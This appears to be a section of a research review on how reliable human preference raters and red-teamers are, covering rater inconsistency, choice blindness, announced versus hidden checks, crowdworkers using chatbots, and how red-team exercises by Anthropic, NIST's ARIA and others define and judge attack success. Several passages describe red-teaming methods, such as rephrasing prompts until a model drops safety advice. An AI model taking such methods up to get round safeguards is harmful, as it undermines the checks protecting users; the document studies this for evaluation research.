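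Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items with very similar meanings, and called a rater inconsistent on a pair if her two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PRISM figure is uncertain, because an appendix gives 54.9% using the same cutoffs on a much larger pool of pairs.

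The clearest cases of inconsistency are 44 in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion, usually because the exchange gave people nothing to have an opinion about. In another 14, the rater seemed to be choosing between reasonable standards. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which someone could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so they can't be used to estimate how common such inconsistency is.

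The evidence from PluriHarms is more debatable. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treated the two requests as equivalent. But raters on average scored the request about ignoring alarms 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a real difference. Even so, a score of 0 for the request that involved suppressing automatic shutdown is hard to defend.

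### Who disappears when inconsistent raters are removed

To see what inconsistency does to a majority verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each PluriHarms rater. They grouped the requests by topic, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much her scores varied within a topic with how much they varied in random selections of her scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within a topic / average variance in random selections of the same size

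A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores varied as much within a topic as across unrelated requests. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those with ratios above it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts.

Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random, used a score of 50 as the boundary between harmful and harmless, and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may be the sum of the two. If so, removing the less consistent half changes about one verdict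 in nine rather than nearly one in five. The 13.2 points that the paper describes as the shift caused by filtering are actually the gap between the two halves. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

Majority verdicts are also unusually easy to change in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled it with borderline requests, on which a few votes can decide the result. Filtering would probably change fewer verdicts in a dataset where most items were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

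More seriously, the ratio may not measure inconsistency at all, because requests about the same topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One rater might score a question about preventing self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95, while another scores both at 90 because the subject alarms her. The first rater is more careful, but her scores vary more within the topic, so she may get the worse ratio. Removing raters with high ratios could then remove some of those most sensitive to differences in harm and keep those who react to the topic.

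The filter removes raters who are more permissive on average, so it reduces the share of permissive views in the data, whether or not those raters are good judges. Li and colleagues had told participants to score the requests according to their own values, so a permissive answer was not a mistake. They also found that disagreement partly varied with people's backgrounds. Those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones, although such traits explained only about 2% of the variation.

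Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio, so the filter probably doesn't exclude any one demographic group. It might still exclude legitimate opinions that no demographic group shares. They also argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. They acknowledge that whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model is still an open question.

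A developer could do this more safely by removing only raters who often contradict themselves on identical items, then checking whether those raters had been more permissive than the rest. If they had, the developer could compare the majority verdicts with and without them before deciding what to train on. In the mole example, a rater who chooses the blunt answer every time she sees the pair is consistent, even if few colleagues agree with her. The developer might reasonably discount a rater who switches back and forth, but her switching may accurately reflect that she finds the two answers about equally good.

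### Choices that somebody has swapped

Wu tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their preference. Fifty Prolific participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, participants saw a page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why they preferred it. On four of these pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The page didn't show the other response or whether the displayed one had been A or B.

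Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps. Wu also had AI models classify the explanations, and checked the results by hand.

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer as if it were the one they had chosen, and praised it as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Such cases are the best evidence that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, which is called choice blindness. Earlier researchers found it using photographs of faces, and their participants noticed only 13% of swaps as they happened.

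Wu states that demand effects cannot explain the result. He cites a study of choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people as support, but did not test the claim in his own experiment. His data also give reason to doubt it, because 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven reported at least one swap during the task, and the other nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards.

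Those nine may have realized their choice had been swapped only when the questionnaire made them think about it. But they may also have noticed at the time and kept quiet, as Orne's theory of the cooperative participant would predict. They were shown a firm statement of what they had chosen and had to explain it in writing. A participant who thought she had clicked the wrong button, or who worried about her approval rating, had good reason to describe whatever was on the screen. The explanations that fitted the original choice are also ambiguous, because the participants who wrote them may have noticed the swap and answered the question they thought the researcher meant to ask.

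Silence of this kind probably doesn't explain all the swaps that seemed to go unnoticed. Even if all 20 of these people noticed all four of their swaps, that would be only 80 of the 200. The other 120 (60%) happened to people who never showed any awareness. If none of those people noticed a swap, between 60% and 91% of all swaps went unnoticed. The share could be lower if some of them noticed and never mentioned it. Wu's data therefore support choice blindness in many participants, but not his claim to have ruled out demand effects.

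The result also doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The swap came after the participants had chosen, and ordinary labelling software doesn't reverse people's choices (Wu corrupted labels deliberately in a separate experiment on reward models). Many of the preferences may also have been weak, which would have given participants little reason to remember which answer they picked. They agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance.

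The right remedy depends on whether raters miss a swap or notice it and say nothing, though Wu argues that the distinction makes no practical difference because the data look the same either way. A button marked "this is not the answer I chose" would help raters who notice but don't like to complain, but would do little for those who don't notice. A developer could test this by giving a random half of raters the button and a promise that using it will not affect their pay. If reports rose from 9% to 40%, much of what Wu measured as blindness would turn out to be politeness or caution.

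## What happens to accuracy when checks are announced or hidden

Announced checks measure how accurately raters work when they know they are being tested. The result applies to the rest of their work only if they are equally accurate when there is no test. Suppose a rater labels 200 items a week, 20 of them in an announced check. If she gets 90% right in the check and 75% right elsewhere, her overall accuracy is 76.5%, but the developer records 90%. More announced checks wouldn't reveal the error, because she would do well on those too.

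Psychologists faced the same problem around 1970. Much of their research on children's behaviour depended on observers, often students, who watched a child and recorded each action under a fixed category. To show that the records were reliable, researchers occasionally had two observers code the same child and reported how often the two agreed. The observers usually knew when this was happening. A few researchers then began to check them secretly as well.

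### The fall in agreement when checks seem to stop

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, found that every observer was less accurate when they thought he couldn't check them than when they knew he was checking. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, put the average fall at 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks. The code had 33 categories and the observers had a median of only six hours' training, so they may not have known it well enough to use it accurately without supervision.

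Inexperience can't be the whole explanation. The observers in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973) had at least three months' training and experience, and they used a simpler code of nine categories. Yet their agreement fell even further than in Reid's experiment, according to *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* (Reid and DeMaster, 1972).

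Reid and DeMaster also ran two small pilot studies. In one, two student assistants coded the play of 15 preschool children, and after three weeks' training they agreed on 82% of entries. The researchers then told them they would be watching different children and that nobody could check their accuracy. In fact, both assistants watched the same child for part of each day. Their agreement fell to 27% on the first day and stayed between 23% and 42% for the next nine days. Two people are too few to show how large the fall usually is.

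In the other pilot, two pairs of observers knew they would be checked occasionally and always knew when. They agreed on 57–66% of entries on ordinary days and on 76% and 72% on the two days with announced checks. One day, all four happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's earlier experiment. Their agreement rose that afternoon almost to the level required in training, then fell again the next day.

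Taplin and Reid compared different kinds of checking in a larger experiment. They trained 18 undergraduates to code a videotape of mothers and children until each student agreed with the standard at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. They then told six students, chosen at random, to expect no more checks. They told another six that a random 20% of their sheets would be checked later, and the remaining six that checks would happen only in announced sessions. The researchers scored every session for all three groups.

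Average agreement fell from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the next. What the students had heard about checks made no detectable difference, and even those who knew that any sheet might count did not stay at their earlier level. But with six students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also planned to mark the sheets only after the last session, so the students had less reason to take a check seriously than a rater who could lose next week's work by failing one.

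Students who were told to expect checks in certain sessions coded significantly more accurately in those sessions than in the ones before and after. The other students' accuracy didn't rise significantly at the same points, so the tape probably wasn't just easier on those days. Apart from writing "to be checked" on their sheets, the students who expected checks were doing the same task as before, so they could evidently code more accurately than they usually did.

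The initial fall is harder to interpret, because the students stopped getting feedback at the same time as the checks seemed to end. Each student had also finished training after two good days, some of which were probably lucky, so scores would have dropped a little anyway. Students trained by the professor who had run the original experiment also did worse than those trained by either of two graduate students. Taplin and Reid wondered whether he had somehow conveyed that he expected accuracy to fall, which would be an expectancy effect.

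*A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman's master's thesis from the mid-1970s, avoids most of these problems. Wildman trained 16 students in the nine-category code for seven hours, then had them rate videotapes of a nursery-school class. In every session, she told them about the checks on some ten-minute blocks but not on others, in random order. They agreed 68.4% of the time when they knew about the check and 63.8% when they didn't. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in the earlier experiments. Wildman may have underestimated the usual gap, since a student who expects a check later in the hour might stay alert throughout.

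Some observers have shown no decline. Fagot and Hagan (1986), in *Coding of interactions*, gave eight people 150 hours of training, then held weekly meetings to give them feedback and discuss unusual cases. Their agreement did not fall in hidden checks. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear whether the training or the meetings prevented a decline.

| Experiment | Categories in the code | Training | Agreement when observers didn't know about the check |
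|---|---|---|---|
| Reid | 33 | Median of 6 hours | About 25 points lower |
| Romanczyk and colleagues | 9 | At least 3 months, including experience | Fell further than in Reid's experiment |
| Reid and DeMaster, first pilot | 33 | 3 weeks | 55 points lower |
| Taplin and Reid | 26 | 4 or 5 one-hour sessions | 16 points lower |
| Wildman | 9 | 7 hours | 5 points lower |
| Fagot and Hagan | Not stated, but complex | 150 hours | No decline detected |

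### Agreeing with whoever is checking

Romanczyk and colleagues had two assessors check observers' records by coding the same behaviour, each with a slightly different version of the coding scheme. When the observers knew which assessor was checking them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they didn't know they were being checked, they agreed much less with both and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor did.

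Effort alone can't explain why the observers agreed more with the assessor they knew about. The researchers compared the same observer records with both assessors' records, so closer watching should have raised agreement with both. Suppose one assessor counts a half-turn in the chair as disruptive and the other doesn't. An observer who starts recording half-turns when she hears that the first assessor is checking has changed what she counts as disruptive.

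The lower count of disruptive behaviour could mean that observers paid less attention and missed some incidents (lower sensitivity), or that they wanted clearer misbehaviour before recording it (a higher threshold). The count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Wildman's results show that agreement figures can hide a difference in threshold. Half of her pairs learned the code from a trainer, and the other half interpreted it themselves. Agreement averaged about 66% in both groups, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour. Students also agreed more with their own partner (70%) than with members of other pairs (62%).

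To find other reasons why checks might overstate accuracy, Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977) had three groups of four observers code classroom videotapes over 22 days. Measured agreement was considerably higher when observers knew who was checking them and when, when nobody was in the room to prevent cheating, and when the researchers compared observers with members of their own group rather than another group. High agreement in an announced check therefore doesn't even prove that people worked accurately during the check, because observers who copy from each other or share a misunderstanding will also agree.

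A rater could likewise choose the hedged answer about the mole for a cautious reviewer, switch to the blunt one when a colleague who dislikes disclaimers takes over, and score well with both. A developer could detect this by having a second reviewer, unknown to the rater, judge the same items independently. If the rater always agrees more with whichever reviewer she has been told about, her score partly measures how well she predicts that reviewer.

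### How far coding behaviour resembles rating AI outputs

Like AI raters, the observers applied written categories to repetitive material after fairly short training, and researchers scored them by their agreement with a standard or with each other. But the observers coded behaviour as it happened, so one who looked away for a few seconds could miss an action for good, whereas a rater can reread an answer. This probably made the observers' accuracy more sensitive to lapses in attention. A rater can still skim the answers and pick one, and her label will look the same as a careful one.

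The percentages don't carry over directly to preference tasks either. Chance agreement is much higher with two answers than with 26 categories, so a fall from 81% to 65% would be worse than it looks. If each answer wins about half the time, kappa would drop from 0.62 to 0.30.

AI raters probably also have different beliefs about unchecked work. Reid and DeMaster's assistants thought that nobody would ever be able to check theirs. An AI rater knows that the developer keeps every label and could later compare it with other people's, so she may be less inclined to relax between checks. But raters who earn a fixed amount per task can make more money by hurrying whenever they think it is safe, unlike Taplin and Reid's students, who were paid by the hour. These experiments are a good reason to distrust scores from announced checks of AI ratings, but they don't justify subtracting 16 or 25 points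 from those scores, especially since most of the experiments involved fewer than 20 people.

### Gold items and trick questions

A developer who hides gold items among ordinary ones has a hidden check only if raters can't pick them out. A rater may recognise one because she has seen it before, because a colleague has described it, or because it contains a glaring error when most comparisons are subtle. How often this happens is unclear and probably varies between projects, but the consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose she gets 75% of ordinary items right, and 98% of the gold items she recognises. If she recognises half of them, and the rest are as hard as ordinary items, her expected score is

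0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 75% = 86.5%

The supposedly hidden check would overstate her ordinary accuracy by 11.5 points. A developer can find out whether raters recognize the gold items by asking them, after a batch, which items they think were tests. If one item in ten was a gold item and raters' guesses are right much more than a tenth of the time, the gold items are not well hidden.

Tests may also change how people judge the items that follow. The closest evidence comes from attention checks in online surveys. A typical check appears to ask which sports a person plays, but a long paragraph of text tells them to ignore the list and click on something else. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap!*, argue that questions like this teach people to expect tricks. *Online survey researchers should be cautious* (2015), a summary from the University of Michigan, reports that participants in their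 two online studies thought more systematically about later questions after answering a trap question. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, add that people who pass an attention check may become warier, or annoyed with the researcher for trying to trick them.

More systematic thinking is useful when a rater is looking for false claims. It is less useful when her label is supposed to represent an ordinary user's judgement because, as Hauser told the university, it may lead people to give answers they wouldn't give in everyday life. A rater who has just caught a planted error might suspect that "probably not" is another one, but the patient with the mole has had no such warning.

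The effect has limits. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) found in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* that earlier attention checks did not make people's answers less susceptible to some well-known influences of survey context. None of these studies asked people to rate AI outputs, so they leave open whether gold items make raters more suspicious of the answers between them.

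### When a language model does the rating

Gold items measure a rater's accuracy only if she answers them herself. If she pastes both answers about the mole into a chatbot and copies its choice, she may pass every gold item about medical facts while her preference labels record the chatbot's choices. A developer who trains on those labels would then be treating a chatbot's choices as human preferences.

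Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected written answers from crowdworkers, in many cases to evaluate the outputs of AI models, and 44 of those had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. This figure counts researchers, so it doesn't show what share of workers use one. Researchers may miss well-disguised cases. They may also suspect people unfairly, since the most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and some people write blandly or work quickly without AI.

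Crowdworkers' own reports also suggest that the practice is common. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the researchers in the 2026 survey admitted using generative AI for parts of it, although nobody had asked them not to.

Attention checks offer limited protection, since answers from language models can pass standard quality checks (Westwood 2025, cited by Velutharambath and colleagues). Of the 44 surveyed researchers who noticed such answers, 31 had taken precautions when designing their studies. Twenty-one had warned workers not to use language models, 19 had included attention checks and 10 had disabled copying and pasting. The survey asked about these measures only when researchers had noticed a problem, so it can't show how well the measures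 work. Warnings may also give some workers the idea of using a language model.

This evidence concerns written answers, and raters who only have to pick the better of two short replies may find it quicker to choose themselves than to ask a chatbot. They are probably more tempted to use one when the replies are long or they have to justify their choice in writing. A developer who requires explanations to make raters think harder could therefore get fluent explanations written by a chatbot, without the raters having thought about the replies.

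### Choosing a check, and telling people about it

Announced, random and hidden checks answer different questions about a rater's work.

| Check | What the rater knows | What her score describes | Likely effect on her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Which items count | Her work when she is trying to pass | Better during the check, and perhaps no better at other times |
| Random | Any item may count, but not which | Her everyday work on a project with checks | May keep her alert, but did not prevent the fall in Taplin and Reid's experiment |
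| Hidden | Nothing about checks | Her work when she thinks nobody is checking it | None, unless she finds out or suspects |

An announced check can show whether a rater understands the guidelines. If she fails when she is trying to pass, she probably needs more training. If she passes announced checks but does badly on similar items in hidden checks, more training may not help, because she already knows what to do. The developer might instead look at whether her time limit is too short.

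Random checks give the fairest picture of everyday work, as long as the developer draws them from ordinary items instead of planting special ones. The rater can't tell which items count, so she can't save her effort for them. But the results are imprecise for individuals. If a reviewer checks 40 of a rater's 200 items and finds 75% correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 88%. With 50 such raters and 2,000 checked items, the interval for the whole group narrows to about two points either side. A developer can therefore learn a lot about a project from a week of random checks, but not enough to rank its raters.

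Whether hidden checks are fair depends on what raters have been led to believe. It is ordinary quality control not to tell them which items are tests, but it is deception to tell them that nobody is checking, as Reid and his colleagues did. Researchers may be able to defend this deception in a short experiment that does participants no harm. An employer who did the same and then cut someone's pay would have a much weaker case.

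Even honest checks can punish careful people. Suppose a rater gets each gold item right 95% of the time, and the developer dismisses anyone who misses two or more in a round of ten. She has about a 9% chance of failing any one round and a 36% chance of failing at least one of five. Curran and Hauser (2019) also point out that some attention checks can't distinguish inattention from over-thinking or a moment of rebelliousness. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 of the 44 researchers who noticed apparent language-model answers had rejected workers' submissions, although the signs they relied on were often unreliable.

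Telling raters in advance that some unmarked items are tests would remove most of the unfairness. The developer could then no longer measure how people work when they believe nobody is checking, but few raters on a project that logs every click can believe that anyway. Raters should also be able to see the items they failed and challenge the answer key, since someone who thought harder than expected may have found a mistake in it.

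## How red-teamers work and judge under observation

Developers can test raters with gold items and hidden checks because they choose what raters judge, but a red-teamer makes her own material. A red-teamer looking for bad medical advice, for example, would write a question about a mole, read the reply, and keep changing the question until the AI left out the advice to see a doctor. The developer can't write an answer key for that conversation in advance, so it often has only her word for whether the attack worked.

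### What a red-teamer can change

A preference rater who knows that somebody will check her work can read more carefully or pick a different answer, but she still compares the same two answers. A red-teamer can also change what she asks. If the developer counts successful attacks, she has reason to look for failures that nobody will dispute, such as slurs. She may not look for medical advice that is slightly too reassuring, because it may take an expert to recognise, even though it could hurt more people. Once an attack has worked, small variations on it are the quickest way to add to her total, and the developer then records many failures that come from one weakness.

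She may also avoid topics that she doesn't want on record. A log of somebody asking an AI about child abuse or bombs looks bad out of context, and a promise of anonymity won't reassure her if she doesn't believe it. If enough red-teamers avoid a topic, they will find few failures there, even if the AI handles it unsafely.

A red-teamer judging her own attack could be quicker to call a reply harmful because her instructions tell her to expect failures, she has spent time on the attack, and she may hope for money or praise if it worked. But she also knows exactly what she was trying to get, so she may recognise a success that a stranger reading the transcript would miss.

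A lower threshold for calling an attack successful would distort some of a red-teamer's labels more than others. In Anthropic's exercise, an eager worker might rate a doubtful attack 3 instead of 1 on the scale from 0 to 4. But she also had to pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn, whatever her threshold. Inflated success ratings therefore needn't distort the picks, which Anthropic used for training. The picks don't show whether either reply was harmful, though, because she had to choose one even if both were harmless.

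### Anthropic's early exercise

Ganguli and colleagues found that red-teamers' ratings of their own attacks clustered at 0 and 4, with more at 0. On average, they reported success about 35% of the time. Anthropic mostly paid per completed set rather than per success, which rewarded speed but gave workers little reason to exaggerate their success.

To check these ratings, three reviewers scored each transcript in a sample of 1,000, with 500 from each of two versions of Anthropic's largest model. The researchers measured the reviewers' agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

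| Raters | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

The figure of 0.32 is low partly because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. Leaving out the red-teamer raises agreement from 0.49 to 0.55. The red-teamer belongs to three of the six pairs among four raters, so if kappa is treated as an average over pairs, a red-teamer and a reviewer would have agreed at about 0.43, compared with 0.55 for two reviewers. Red-teamers apparently saw their own attacks somewhat differently, but these figures don't show whether they were more generous, stricter or better informed. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal with one another, so red-teamers' pride in their own work can't explain most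 of the disagreement.

The choice of measure also affected what Anthropic learned about its models. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size, but scores from an automated harmlessness model indicated that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Those scores are not an independent check on the workers, because Anthropic trained the harmlessness model on red-teamers' choices.

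The attacks also didn't test the models' ability to write code, although the models had learned from some code in training. Anthropic's staff found other kinds of successful attack that weren't in the published data. When reviewers labelled the sample by topic, child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common labels. Workers may have avoided these topics because Anthropic kept the transcripts, but its instructions had also encouraged them to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, so the two explanations can't be separated using this data.

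Some workers attacked the model on topics they may not have been qualified to judge. If a worker asks how to make a bomb and gets a confident reply, she may rate the attack a success without knowing whether the instructions would work. A reviewer who doesn't know chemistry may agree with her without knowing either.

### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

More recent exercises vary widely in what participants must do and what they receive for it. Feffer and colleagues list payment for 12 of the 38 human exercises in their review and non-monetary incentives for two. One of the two was an in-person public exercise held with CAMLIS 2024, a conference on machine learning in security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that public exercises like this produce meaningful results and could work in many countries.

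One exercise was part of ARIA, an AI application testing programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a paid public competition, and Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a paid engagement with security professionals. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and Jo, 2026) describes another paid exercise, which asked 20 South Koreans who face prejudice because they graduated from less prestigious colleges to look for stereotypes in AI outputs.

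| Exercise | Task or rules | Incentive | Length and number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot | Make applications break their rules in three scenarios | Not money | Weeks; 100–999 |
| CAMLIS 2024 | Look for specific kinds of harm, in teams | Not money | Hours or days; under 100 |
| Zou and colleagues | Produce behaviour in five named categories | Money | Length not listed; at least 1,000 |
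| Lin and colleagues | Work as in a professional security test, without damaging actions | Money | Hours or days; under 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | Look for stereotypes, with suggested strategies | Money | Under an hour; 20 |

These differences could affect what people find. Competitors in a contest have more reason than ARIA's volunteers to focus on what the judges accept. The categories named in the instructions also limit the search. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can't rule out harms that participants weren't told to look for. In their experiment with AI attackers, 21.7% of attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. When the instructions defined harm, 15.1% succeeded, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. The researchers didn't vary examples and definitions independently, so other differences between the instructions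 may have contributed. People might also respond to the instructions differently than the AI attackers did.

Their lists of human exercises don't record whether independent raters confirmed the findings. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) is more informative, because it describes an exercise in which professional annotators labelled the conversations and red-teamers reported their own results. Five organisations submitted seven applications for planning trips, planning meals or learning about a TV series without spoilers.

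NIST (2025) told red-teamers to interact with each application adversarially and "break" its guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not tell people. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* also invited them to join "the community working to make AI systems better". They therefore had a purpose and a reason to expect failures, even without prize money. An application also failed if it withheld information it was supposed to give. Under such a rule, a red-teamer testing medical advice could report an answer about the mole as too evasive or too bold.

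Afterwards, red-teamers wrote down how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how often success had been obvious. The number of attempts matters because ten successes in twelve attempts mean something different from ten in 200. Asking how often success was obvious lets red-teamers report doubts about whether their attacks worked.

In ARIA's example results, red-teamers' reports indicated less risk than annotators' labels did, so the results don't show red-teamers exaggerating. NIST turned both into risk scores out of 10, where higher means more risk. For three applications, red-teamers' reports of successful attacks gave scores of 2.0, 3.1 and 1.9, while annotators' labels for broken guardrails in the red-team conversations gave 3.9, 5.4 and 4.2. However, the two scores don't measure quite the same thing, because red-teamers counted attacks and annotators labelled conversations.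 A red-teamer who succeeded once in five attempts could report a 20% success rate for a conversation that an annotator simply marked as a violation. Red-teamers may also have overlooked cases where the application withheld too much.

The annotators themselves needed calibration. Before calibration, they recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, so 29% of their definite answers were violations. In the calibrated labels, the figure was 18% (49 of 267). This drop may reflect how unclear cases were treated rather than annotators becoming stricter about what counts as a violation. The 29% leaves out 111 "unable to determine" answers and 223 cases in which annotators never reached the question because of their answer to an earlier one. If all of these count as "no violation found", the share before calibration was 19%, almost the same as afterwards. These figures also cover ARIA's other kinds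 of testing, so they don't show how often red-teamers were right.

An independent rater who disagrees with a red-teamer isn't necessarily correct. Kim and colleagues chose people who had experienced the stereotype because such people are best placed to recognise its subtler forms. A reviewer from a prestigious university might see nothing wrong with a reply that one of these participants rightly found demeaning. But participants felt empowered by their role as guardians of the AI ecosystem, which could have made them keener to find failures. Checking their findings would require reviewers with similar experience who hadn't written the attacks.

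Red-teamers and reviewers may also mean different things by success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave no definition. Only 13 used human annotation to judge results. The others mostly relied on automated evaluators, such as another language model or a search for phrases that signal a refusal.

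Wan and colleagues ran eight such evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs from automated attacks on two models. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 outputs, nearly always that the attack had failed. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs that a human annotator had labelled as successes, so they were least reliable on successful attacks. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

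Some of these disagreements come from treating obedience as harm. In one example from Wan and colleagues, an AI asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true. An evaluator that looks only for refusals counts this as a successful attack, although the headline is unlikely to fool anyone. A red-teamer who had spent an hour trying to get any fake news at all might count it too. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much weight they give to obeying the request and how much to the possible consequences. The first author alone provided the human labels, so they are a consistent point of comparison but don't prove which evaluator was right.

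### Distress among red-teamers

Red-teamers read harmful material for hours and, unlike most other raters, help to produce it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on how this affects them, but cites a study in which red-teamers, content moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological difficulties. Red-teamers also have to imagine how somebody would do harm, which can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's moral code. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) emphasises the strain of repeatedly playing malicious people and argues that employers should treat red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue.

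*Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. All had handled harmful AI-generated content. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Interviews like these can describe the work and its difficulties, but they can't show how common distress is among red-teamers.

Anthropic found little distress in its early survey, but it surveyed reviewers rather than red-teamers. Reviewers rated how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for afraid and 1.73 for attentive, based on only 49 responses from 15 people. Answering was optional, and reviewers received the survey through a chat channel where they talked to the research staff. This may have encouraged cheerful answers, even though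 Anthropic removed identifying details. Reviewers could also preview a transcript and skip it, so the results don't show how people would feel if they had to read everything.

This research concerns welfare and doesn't measure whether distress changes what people call harmful. Distress could plausibly make them either less or more likely to object. Someone who has read a thousand violent replies may object only to more extreme ones, while another person may become alarmed by anything on the subject. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained raters would also apply to red-teamers, but it doesn't add evidence about which way their judgements move.

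Protecting red-teamers can change the results even when their judgement stays the same. They should surely be allowed to avoid subjects that upset them, but the developer will then get fewer attacks on those subjects. The developer can record which topics people skipped and ask trained specialists to cover them, so that nobody mistakes a gap in the data for evidence of safety.

### When failures are rare

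A red-team dataset contains far more failures than ordinary conversations do, which can change how carefully people look for them. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Radiologists, for example, missed more cancers in their ordinary workflow than in a test session.

The effect is also large outside medicine. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of trials. Drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

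One explanation for why people miss these targets is that after many trials without one, they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. A rater who has passed 200 harmless answers in a row might similarly click "fine" before she reaches the end of the next one. Looking away at the wrong moment doesn't fully explain the misses, because *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on.

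A higher threshold is another possible explanation, and it needn't mean the rater is careless. The invented rater from the earlier example saw harmless outputs as 0 on average and harmful ones as 1.5. If 35% of outputs are harmful and she considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, she will make the fewest mistakes with a threshold of about 1.2, which catches 63% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, her best threshold is about 3.8, which makes her right about nearly every output but catches just 1% of the harmful ones. For her to keep catching harmful outputs, the developer has to make clear that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

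Suppose she starts with a threshold of 1.0 on a red-team set in which 35% of outputs are harmful, roughly the share of attacks that Anthropic's workers called successful. She then moves to ordinary conversations, where 1% are harmful.

| Outputs | Threshold | Harmful outputs she misses | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team set, 35% harmful | 1.0 | 31% | 70% |
| Ordinary use, 1% harmful | 1.0 | 31% | 4% |
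| Ordinary use, 1% harmful | 2.0 | 69% | 12% |

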